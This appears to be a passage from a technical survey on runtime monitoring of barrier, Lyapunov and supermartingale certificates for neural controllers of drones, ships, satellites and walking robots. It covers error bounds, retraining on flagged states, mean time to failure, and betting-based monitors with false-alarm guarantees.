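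For the fourth case, the monitor estimates B' from two successive states:

B' ≈ (B(xₙ₊₁) − B(xₙ))/Δt

Here Δt is the time between observations. The monitor therefore has to wait for the next state before it can judge the current one.

The vehicle approaching the wall illustrates such a warning. With the sign reversed, its barrier function is B = d − v²/2. In the run from the docking section, B falls by 4 per second until the vehicle brakes at second 3. The condition fails just after second 2, when B drops below 4. The monitor therefore warns almost a second before the last chance to brake, even though this run never becomes unsafe because the vehicle brakes in time.

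### The error in the estimated derivative

Yu and colleagues bound the error of the estimate by

ε = ½ · Δt · C_f · (C_B·L_f + C_f·L_B)

C_f is the highest speed at which the state can move, and C_B is the steepest slope of B. L_f and L_B limit how quickly the motion and the slope change from one state to another. These four constants limit how fast B' can change during a run. The estimate is the average of B' between the two observations, so it differs from B' at the first observation by at most half of the largest possible change in B' over that interval.

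This error doesn't cause false warnings if the readings are exact. If B(xₙ) is positive and the condition holds until the next observation, B(xₙ₊₁) is at least e^(−Δt)B(xₙ). The monitor warns only if B(xₙ₊₁) is below (1 − Δt)B(xₙ), which is smaller, so a warning means the condition failed somewhere between the two observations.

Confirming the condition at a state is harder, because the estimate must satisfy it by a margin of at least ε. The same bound applies to the derivative of a Lyapunov function. For x' = −x + x³ and V = x², with states between −0.9 and 0.9 and an observation every 0.1 seconds, ε is about 0.064. Within 0.18 of the equilibrium, V falls at a rate below ε, so the estimate cannot confirm that V is falling there.

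The drone's monitor cannot compute ε, because C_f and L_f describe the unknown dynamics. Yu and colleagues conclude only that short intervals give good precision. With a real sensor, however, short intervals magnify measurement error. If each value of B is off by up to 0.01, the estimate can be off by 0.2 at intervals of 0.1 seconds and by 2 at intervals of 0.01 seconds.

### Checking a Lyapunov function

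For convergence, the monitor uses a Lyapunov function V and warns in three cases:

- The drone is at its destination but V is not 0.
- V is negative.
- The drone is away from its destination, V is positive, and its estimated rate of change is 0 or more.

All three are violations of the certificate. The monitor never reports a violation of the property itself.

If the drone hovers in place before reaching its destination, at a state where V is positive, V stays constant and the monitor warns after two observations. The drone may still arrive later, so the warning shows only that V is not a valid Lyapunov function for this controller.

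Conversely, a run can fail to converge to its goal without causing a warning. Suppose the goal is 0, V = x², and the state follows x' = 1 − x from x = 2. Then x = 1 + e^(−t), so V falls at every moment, but x converges to 1 instead of 0. The decrease condition fails at x = 1, which the run approaches but never reaches. By contrast, if a barrier function's conditions hold at every moment of an infinite run, that run is safe.

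If V must decrease at a minimum rate, given by V' ≤ −0.1V, the same run produces a violation after about 2.9 time units. This stricter condition implies an exponential bound with fixed constants, which a finite run can refute.

Yu and colleagues design the network so that V is never negative, but V can still be 0 away from the destination. None of the three checks applies to such a state either, so a drone could hover there forever without a warning.

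### Forecasting a violation

The second monitor in the drone study is predictive and handles only safety. After each observation, it estimates the time until three events: the drone enters the unsafe set, B becomes negative, or the non-decreasing condition fails. It warns if any of these times is below a threshold that the user sets. (One formula in the paper has the comparison the other way round, but the introduction and the results fit this version.)

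The monitor assumes only a maximum acceleration, without using the drone's equations, and searches for the accelerations that would bring about each event soonest. For example, a drone that hovers 9 metres from an unsafe region and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared needs at least 3 seconds to reach it. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the monitor warns a hovering drone only when the distance is below 4 metres, but it does so even if the controller would keep the drone still. Because the search is approximate, it can miss the fastest route and warn too late.

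In the drone and ship runs that Yu and colleagues plot, the estimated time until B becomes negative crosses zero before the estimated time until a collision does, so tracking B gave an earlier warning.

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, forecast the system's current path by fitting a polynomial through its most recent states and extending it into the future. This forecast can follow a smooth turn, whereas one that assumes constant velocity would go straight. For smooth motion, the error m steps ahead is of order (mτ)^(l+1) + τ, where τ is the time between observations and l is the degree of the polynomial. The polynomial forecast should cause fewer unnecessary warnings than a worst-case search, but it can miss a sudden manoeuvre.

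### Retraining on the flagged states

Yu and colleagues use the warnings to repair the controller and the barrier function:

1. Draw random starting states, run the controller from each, and collect every state that the monitor flags.
2. Sort the flagged states into starting states, unsafe states and states where B is at least 0.
3. Retrain both networks with a penalty for each broken condition: negative B at a starting state, positive B at an unsafe state, or B falling too fast. To repair only the certificate, keep the controller fixed.

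The method repeats these steps until the monitor finds no more violations. The second step discards some warnings, because a safe state with negative B belongs to one of the three groups only if it is a starting state.

They monitored 1,000 drone runs and compared their monitors with one that flags only unsafe states. They then tested each result on 50 more runs. The predictive monitor's thresholds follow the order of the three events above.

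| Monitor used for repair | Violations found | Time outside unsafe set | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time non-decreasing condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Plain | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive (0, 0, −1) | 146 | 99.06% | 100.00% | 90.11% |
| Predictive (0, 1, −5) | 355 | 98.67% | 100.00% | 90.12% |
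| Predictive (2, 2, 0) | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

The certificate monitor led to a safer controller than the plain monitor, although it found fewer violations. A likely reason is that the plain monitor supplies only states in which the collision has already happened, while the certificate monitor also supplies states from before the collision. The certificate monitor and the predictive monitors differ too little to rank them on 50 runs, especially since the averages have no error bars.

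The safety rate in the third column is a share of time, not of flights. In a two-minute flight, the average time in the unsafe set fell from 7.2 seconds to 4.1 with plain monitoring and to 1.0 with the certificate monitor. The average is not enough to determine how many of the 50 flights included a collision, since about one second in every flight would give the same average as 52 seconds in a single flight.

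An average below 100% means that at least one of the 50 flights entered the unsafe set, so the repaired controllers still violate the requirement, although they are safer than the original.

The repaired barrier functions are not valid either. With the certificate monitor, the non-decreasing condition still failed 9% of the time. The test flights also spent 0.87% of the time in the unsafe set, while B was at least 0 practically all the time. If both figures come from the same flights, B was at least 0 at unsafe states, where it should have been negative.

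### A ship and a drone with a Lyapunov function

The second test system is a ship on a river with 32 other ships. Its controller, from the SABLAS method, already kept it safe nearly 100% of the time, but its barrier function broke the required conditions much more often than the ship became unsafe. Yu and colleagues therefore kept the controller and retrained only the barrier function, using 15,000 runs in the first round and another 20,000 in the second. The retrained function broke the conditions significantly less often. The drone's barrier function improved similarly when they kept its controller fixed.

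As the ship example shows, a controller can work well even when its certificate is violated. The pendulum with the weak motor also returned upright from a state where its Lyapunov function V was rising. But a warning does show that the certificate cannot serve as a proof for the system as it is.

Monitoring the certificate can be useful if engineers have already verified it against a model. For example, the hand-built V for the pendulum is valid without the tilted mounting. With the tilt, V oscillates around 0.01 as the pendulum settles, instead of falling to 0. A monitor with accurate readings would report that V sometimes rises, which shows that the real pendulum does not follow the verified model.

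In an appendix, Yu and colleagues trained a Lyapunov function, V, for the drone. The original method did not include one. They monitored 25,000 runs and collected 3,000 violations. After they retrained the controller and V together, V decreased 91.32% of the time, up from 83.13%.

This percentage does not show whether V falls overall. If V fell by 0.01 in 91% of the steps and rose by 0.2 in the other 9%, it would grow in the long run. In another experiment, they repaired a publicly available controller together with both certificates. The drone then reached its target in fewer steps on average, which is direct evidence of faster arrival but not of convergence.

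### Beyond the visited states

Yu and colleagues state that their method provides no guarantees for the repaired controllers. Retraining could make a controller worse, although they did not observe this. They recommend starting with a controller that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

Even if retraining continued until the warnings stopped, the absence of warnings would be evidence only about the states the drone visited. As with the docking simulations, many flights without warnings would give only a statistical bound on the probability of a warning in flights of the same kind and length.

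This statistical guarantee needs a further assumption to cover the time between observations. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, learn barrier functions from sampled runs and bound the probability that the certificate fails on a new continuous run. To cover the gaps, they tighten the condition on B' by twice the error bound ε above. Calculating this margin requires assuming limits on the unknown dynamics, and the guarantee holds only up to a fixed time T. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) divides such methods into those that rely on random sampling, limits on how fast functions can change, or known structure in the system.

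### Checking the states ahead

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone study and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) as monitoring neural Lyapunov certificates in deterministic systems. But Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu develop and test their method only for barrier functions, and mention Lyapunov functions as a possible extension.

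This monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time, and checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region rather than only at visited states. It requires a model of the system and limits on the control inputs, but not a description of the controller. If each check finishes before the next observation, a verdict of "valid" guarantees that the conditions hold along the run until a chosen time h ahead. For a vehicle, h could be the time it needs to stop.

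Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on one satellite approaching another. One barrier network had eight layers of 16 neurons, and a conventional verifier had not finished checking it after two hours. The monitor found violations of the barrier conditions during simulated runs. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for all the networks and horizons tested, well within the 100 milliseconds between control commands.

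The number of warnings depended on the horizon. For a network with 16 layers, the monitor flagged 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A longer horizon gives a backup controller more time, but the flagged violation may be at a state the satellite would never reach. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a backup may react too late if the system is already close to leaving the invariant set.

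Extending the method to Lyapunov functions could detect some failures to converge that the drone monitor would miss. In the example where x approaches 1 instead of 0, V falls at every visited state. But if the region always extends at least a fixed distance around the current state, it eventually includes x = 1, where V' is 0, so the monitor can report the violation.

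## Stability under noise: a walking robot and a monitor that bets

The drone's monitor could treat a single forbidden change in a certificate as a violation because the motion model had no randomness. A walking robot meets slightly different ground at every step, and this noise changes both what engineers can require of the robot and what they can conclude from a run.

A rimless wheel, one of the simplest models of walking, is a hub with spokes that rolls down a slope from one spoke to the next. On an even slope of 8 degrees, a wheel with eight spokes settles into a steady roll that continues forever. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, let the slope vary at random from step to step. Occasionally the ground slows the wheel so much that it cannot get over the next spoke, which they count as a fall.

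Under many kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise, a walking robot is certain to fall in the long run. Suppose there is a fixed q > 0 such that, from any state, the chance of falling within the next ten steps is at least q. Then the chance of staying upright for k blocks of ten steps is at most (1 − q)^k, which goes to 0 as k grows. "Never falls" is still a safety property, but almost every run eventually violates it.

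### Mean time to failure

Byl and Tedrake call such machines *metastable*. Calling the machine "stable" would be wrong because it will fall, but it may walk for a very long time first, so "unstable" would be misleading. In their slides for *Stability of passive dynamic walking on uneven terrain*, they contrast the question "Is your walker stable?" with "How stable is your walker?"

Their answer is the mean time to failure, the average number of steps before a fall. Let m(x) be this average from state x. It is 0 for a fallen machine, and otherwise

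m(x) = 1 + the average of m over the possible next states

With finitely many states, this is a system of linear equations that a computer can solve. Byl and Tedrake divided the wheel's speeds into 250 values. For a slope with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, they found a mean time to failure of about 643,600 steps.

This number can distinguish machines that seem equally stable without noise. Byl and Tedrake compared two models, each with two rigid legs joined at the hip but with different mass distributions. On a constant 4-degree slope, both walk forever from suitable starting states. When the slope varied with a standard deviation of half a degree, one lasted about 180,000 steps on average and the other about 20.

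It also gives a controller something to maximise. For a motorised version on ground whose height changed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step, the best controller they found without a view of the ground lasted 76 steps on average, while one that was given the height of the next step lasted 12,000.

### What a walk without a fall shows

Suppose a robot falls with probability 1 in 10,000 at every step, so its mean time to failure is 10,000 steps. It has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a test of that length would usually show no fall. Its chance of surviving drops to 37% over 10,000 steps and 0.005% over 100,000.

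If a robot takes n steps without falling, its fall probability per step is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the probability were higher, the robot would complete n steps without falling less than 5% of the time. A walk of 1,000 steps without a fall therefore shows, at that confidence, only that the mean time to failure is at least about 330 steps. Showing that the mean is at least 10,000 steps takes about 30,000 steps without a fall, and a robot with a true mean of 20,000 would complete that test only 22% of the time.

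This calculation assumes that the probability of falling stays the same from step to step. Byl and Tedrake's analysis supports this assumption for the wheel, because the influence of its starting speed roughly halves with every step. After a few steps, a wheel that is still rolling has much the same distribution of speeds whatever its starting speed. Byl and Tedrake also found that most falls happen suddenly at ordinary speeds, not after a gradual slowdown, so watching the speed would give little warning.

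Without a constant fall probability, clean walks of 1,000 steps limit only the chance of falling within 1,000 steps, as with the docking simulations.

An early fall also cannot disprove a claim that the robot's mean time to failure is at least 10,000 steps, though it makes the claim hard to believe. If the claim is true and the probability of falling is the same at every step, the robot falls within its first five steps at most 0.05% of the time.

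### Certificates that decrease on average

A *supermartingale certificate* is a function of the state whose value after the next step, averaged over the noise, must not exceed a limit set by the current state. For safety, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not increase on average. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state x is then at most B(x).

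Such a function cannot help with a robot that must eventually fall, because B would have to be at least 1 everywhere. An engineer can instead limit the requirement to N steps, as with the heater that has a finite life. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) covers conditions for this case, including one that lets B rise by at most a constant c per step on average. Under that condition, the chance of failure within N steps is at most B(x) + cN. For the robot that falls once in 10,000 steps, let B be 0 before a fall and 1 after it. With c = 1/10,000, the bound for 1,000 steps is 10%, close to the true 9.5%. For 100,000 steps, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

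*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses a *ranking supermartingale* to show convergence. This function V is never negative and falls by at least some ε > 0 on average at every step outside a target set. From a starting state x, the system therefore reaches the target set with probability 1, in at most V(x)/ε steps on average. It then stays there, under the paper's assumption that no possible noise can push it out.

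The walking machines with unbounded noise have no such set of upright states, because the ground can eventually tip them out of any set of upright states, but the fallen state does qualify. By the equation for m, the mean time to failure drops by exactly 1 per step on average until the machine falls. The mean time to failure is therefore a ranking supermartingale with ε = 1, which proves that the machine will fall.

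### A robot on a hill

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate their monitor with a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once the distance is at most 1. Each step moves it 0.01 closer with probability ¾ or 0.01 farther away with probability ¼. The certificate is the distance, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. The robot therefore arrives with probability 1, after 1,800 steps on average.

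Now suppose a hill between distances 7 and 3 is missing from the model. The hill increases the probability of slipping by an amount that rises from 0 at distance 7 to a at distance 5, then falls back to 0 at distance 3. For any a > 0, the distance no longer falls by 0.005 on average anywhere on the hill, so the certificate's condition fails there.

One slip does not show that the certificate is invalid, because the distance rises on a quarter of all steps even when the certificate is valid. A longer sequence of slips does not prove it either, since any sequence of advances and slips can occur by chance on flat ground. A monitor that must never raise a false alarm could therefore never raise an alarm at all. Giacobbe and colleagues instead let the user choose a small probability δ that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm.

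### Score, stake and wealth

The monitor plays a betting game against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats three operations:

1. Before each step, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past observations.
2. After the step, compute a score from the change in the certificate. For this robot, the score is (change in distance + 0.005)/0.02, which is −¼ for an advance and +¾ for a slip.
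3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × score. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ.

With δ = 0.05, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20. On flat ground, the average score is 0, because three advances cancel one slip. On the hill, the average score equals the extra probability of slipping.

If the stake is always 0.2, an advance multiplies the wealth by 0.95 and a slip multiplies it by 1.15. Whether the wealth grows over many steps depends on the average change in its logarithm. The table shows this average for fixed probabilities of slipping.

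| Probability of slipping | Average score | Average change in log wealth per step | Steps from 1 to 20 at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (flat ground) | 0 | −0.0035 | – |
| 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.0084 | 356 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.0204 | 147 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0442 | 68 |

A monitor with a larger stake detects a strong violation sooner but loses more wealth while the certificate holds. With a stake of 1 and a slip probability of 0.5, its wealth would reach 20 in about 22 steps. On flat ground, the same stake would halve its wealth about every nine steps.

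Even with the stake of 0.2, the monitor's wealth has typically dropped to about 0.12 by the time the robot reaches the hill, after about 600 steps. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore keep part of the initial wealth in reserve and use it to open new betting accounts at intervals. The alarm depends on the total of the reserve and all accounts.

The monitor chooses the stake that would have done best on past scores, which can be weighted in three ways. Uniform weighting counts all stored scores equally, temporal weighting favours recent scores, and spatial weighting favours scores from states near the current one. Spatial weighting helps when a system keeps returning to a small region where the certificate fails, because scores from earlier visits help set the stake on the next visit.

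### Ville's inequality

If the certificate is valid, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by *Ville's inequality*.

To prove the bound, suppose the monitor stops betting when its wealth reaches 20 or after N steps, whichever comes first. Its average wealth at that point is at most 1. If the wealth reaches 20 within N steps with probability q, the average is at least 20q, because wealth is never negative. So q is at most 1/20. This bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for an infinite run.

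An ordinary significance test lacks this guarantee when repeated after every observation. Even on flat ground, a test with a 5% error rate at each step would eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1. Cao and colleagues describe the difference as one between Markov's inequality, which bounds the wealth at one fixed time, and Ville's inequality, which bounds it over the whole run.

Giacobbe and colleagues also consider the case where a certificate is valid at first and fails later. The chance of an alarm before the first violation is at most δ. They do not count alarms after that violation as false, even if the certificate's condition holds again by then.

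### How long detection takes

Ville's inequality does not guarantee that the monitor ever detects a violation. For that, Giacobbe and colleagues assume that the violation persists for N observations in a row, with an average score of at least ε each time, given the past. They also assume that no score exceeds 1, and that one betting account starts this period with wealth ρ and keeps its stake at ε/2. The monitor then raises an alarm by the end of the period with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

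N ≥ (8/ε²) log(1/(δργ))

where log is the natural logarithm. The ε² appears because a small advantage allows only a small stake. With a stake of ε/2, the log wealth grows by at least ε²/4 per observation on average. The proof sets aside half of this growth to allow for bad luck.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula requires about 6,600 observations. Dividing δ by ten adds only about 1,800, but halving ε raises the total to about 26,500.

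A mild hill may be too short for any betting strategy to detect reliably. With a = 0.0625, the robot spends about 920 steps on the hill. Over those steps, even a monitor that knew the slip probability at every point and always chose the best stake would raise its log wealth by only about 3.3 on average. To raise an alarm, its wealth must grow from 1 to 20, a log increase of 3.0, so runs with below-average gains would often end without one.

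This limit applies to every method that keeps false alarms rare. Suppose the probability of slipping on a long flat stretch is 0.2501 instead of 0.25, which violates the certificate. Over 10,000 steps, the two probabilities produce almost the same distribution of runs. A monitor that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of valid runs can therefore raise an alarm in at most about 6% of invalid ones. A longer run would separate them, but for any fixed length there is a violation too small to detect. The same difficulty arose without noise in the section on adaptive control, where a shrinking error hid a growing part.

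### Experiments

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitors on systems for which they could calculate the certificate's average change exactly. The table shows how many of 50 runs triggered an alarm, with δ = 0.05. The linear controller brings a moving mass to rest while random forces act on it.

| System and change | Observations in violation | Average score there | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
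|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 25% | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, 12% less heating | 38% | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0.0056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, inflow bursts with probability 0.45 | 11% | 0.0062 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% less feedback | 100% | 0.0096 | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% less feedback | 100% | 0.038 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

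When the building gets 8% less heating, the certificate fails on a quarter of the observations, but the average score over the whole run is negative. The monitor therefore bets little under uniform weighting, while spatial weighting identifies the temperatures at which the scores are positive.

With 5% less feedback, the certificate fails at every observation, yet the monitors raise an alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. With ε = 0.0096 and the other values unchanged, the formula requires more than 700,000 observations, but no run had more than 32,768. The formula is conservative, though. With 20% less feedback, it would require about 45,000 observations, but half of the runs triggered an alarm within about 2,300 under each of the three weightings.

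Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 trained neural controllers with their certificates, under disturbances such as gusts and faulty sensor readings. When the monitors tested only whether the certificate avoids increasing on average, those with spatial weighting raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for each of the other weightings. These alarm rates can't be treated as detection rates because nobody knows exactly which runs contained a violation. The researchers had changed the systems' motion to obtain longer runs and did not verify the certificates for the changed motion.

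### What the scores must satisfy

The false-alarm guarantee requires every score to be at least −1, because a lower score could make the wealth negative. The monitor therefore needs, before each step, a limit on how far the certificate can fall during that step. If the certificate is never negative, its current value is a valid limit.

But a loose limit can make a monitor miss violations. If the hill robot's monitor uses only the facts that the distance is never negative and that its required average change is never positive, it divides each change in distance by the current distance without first adding 0.005. The average score is then positive only where the robot moves backward on average, so hills with a ≤ 0.25 give no evidence against the certificate. At a = 0.75, the average score at the steepest point is only 0.002, compared with 0.75 under the sharper scoring.

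The detection formula also needs an upper limit on the scores, which excludes rare, large jumps. Suppose a certificate normally falls by 0.01 per step but rises by 2,000 once every 100,000 steps on average. Overall, it rises by about 0.01 per step on average, but 99% of 1,000-step runs contain no jump and look better than required.

For systems that move continuously, Giacobbe and colleagues assume that the process stops when it first leaves the region where the condition applies. Otherwise the process could leave and return undetected between two observations. They also assume the monitor observes the state itself. With a noisy sensor, a reading that is too low tends to be followed by a higher one, so the certificate can appear to rise on average even when it does not.

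### What an alarm means

As with the drone's monitor, an alarm is about the certificate, and alone it doesn't show whether the system will reach its goal. An alarm can occur on a hill with a = 0.0625, where the robot still moves toward the target everywhere and arrives about 120 steps late on average. It can also occur with a = 0.75, where the robot never arrives because it slips back every time it reaches distance 5.

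The same is true of Cao and colleagues' monitor for barrier functions, which also bets on observed changes. Its guarantee applies to each run separately, so a monitor with a 5% limit could average up to five false alarms in 100 valid runs.

For runs of fixed length, Cao and colleagues can also vary the alarm threshold over time. A higher threshold early in the run preserves the false-alarm limit. Another setting detects violations earlier but allows more false alarms, up to a limit they calculate.

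They also connected the monitors to a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. When an alarm triggered a predefined intervention, fewer runs became unsafe. Evaluating the barrier functions and updating the monitors took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.
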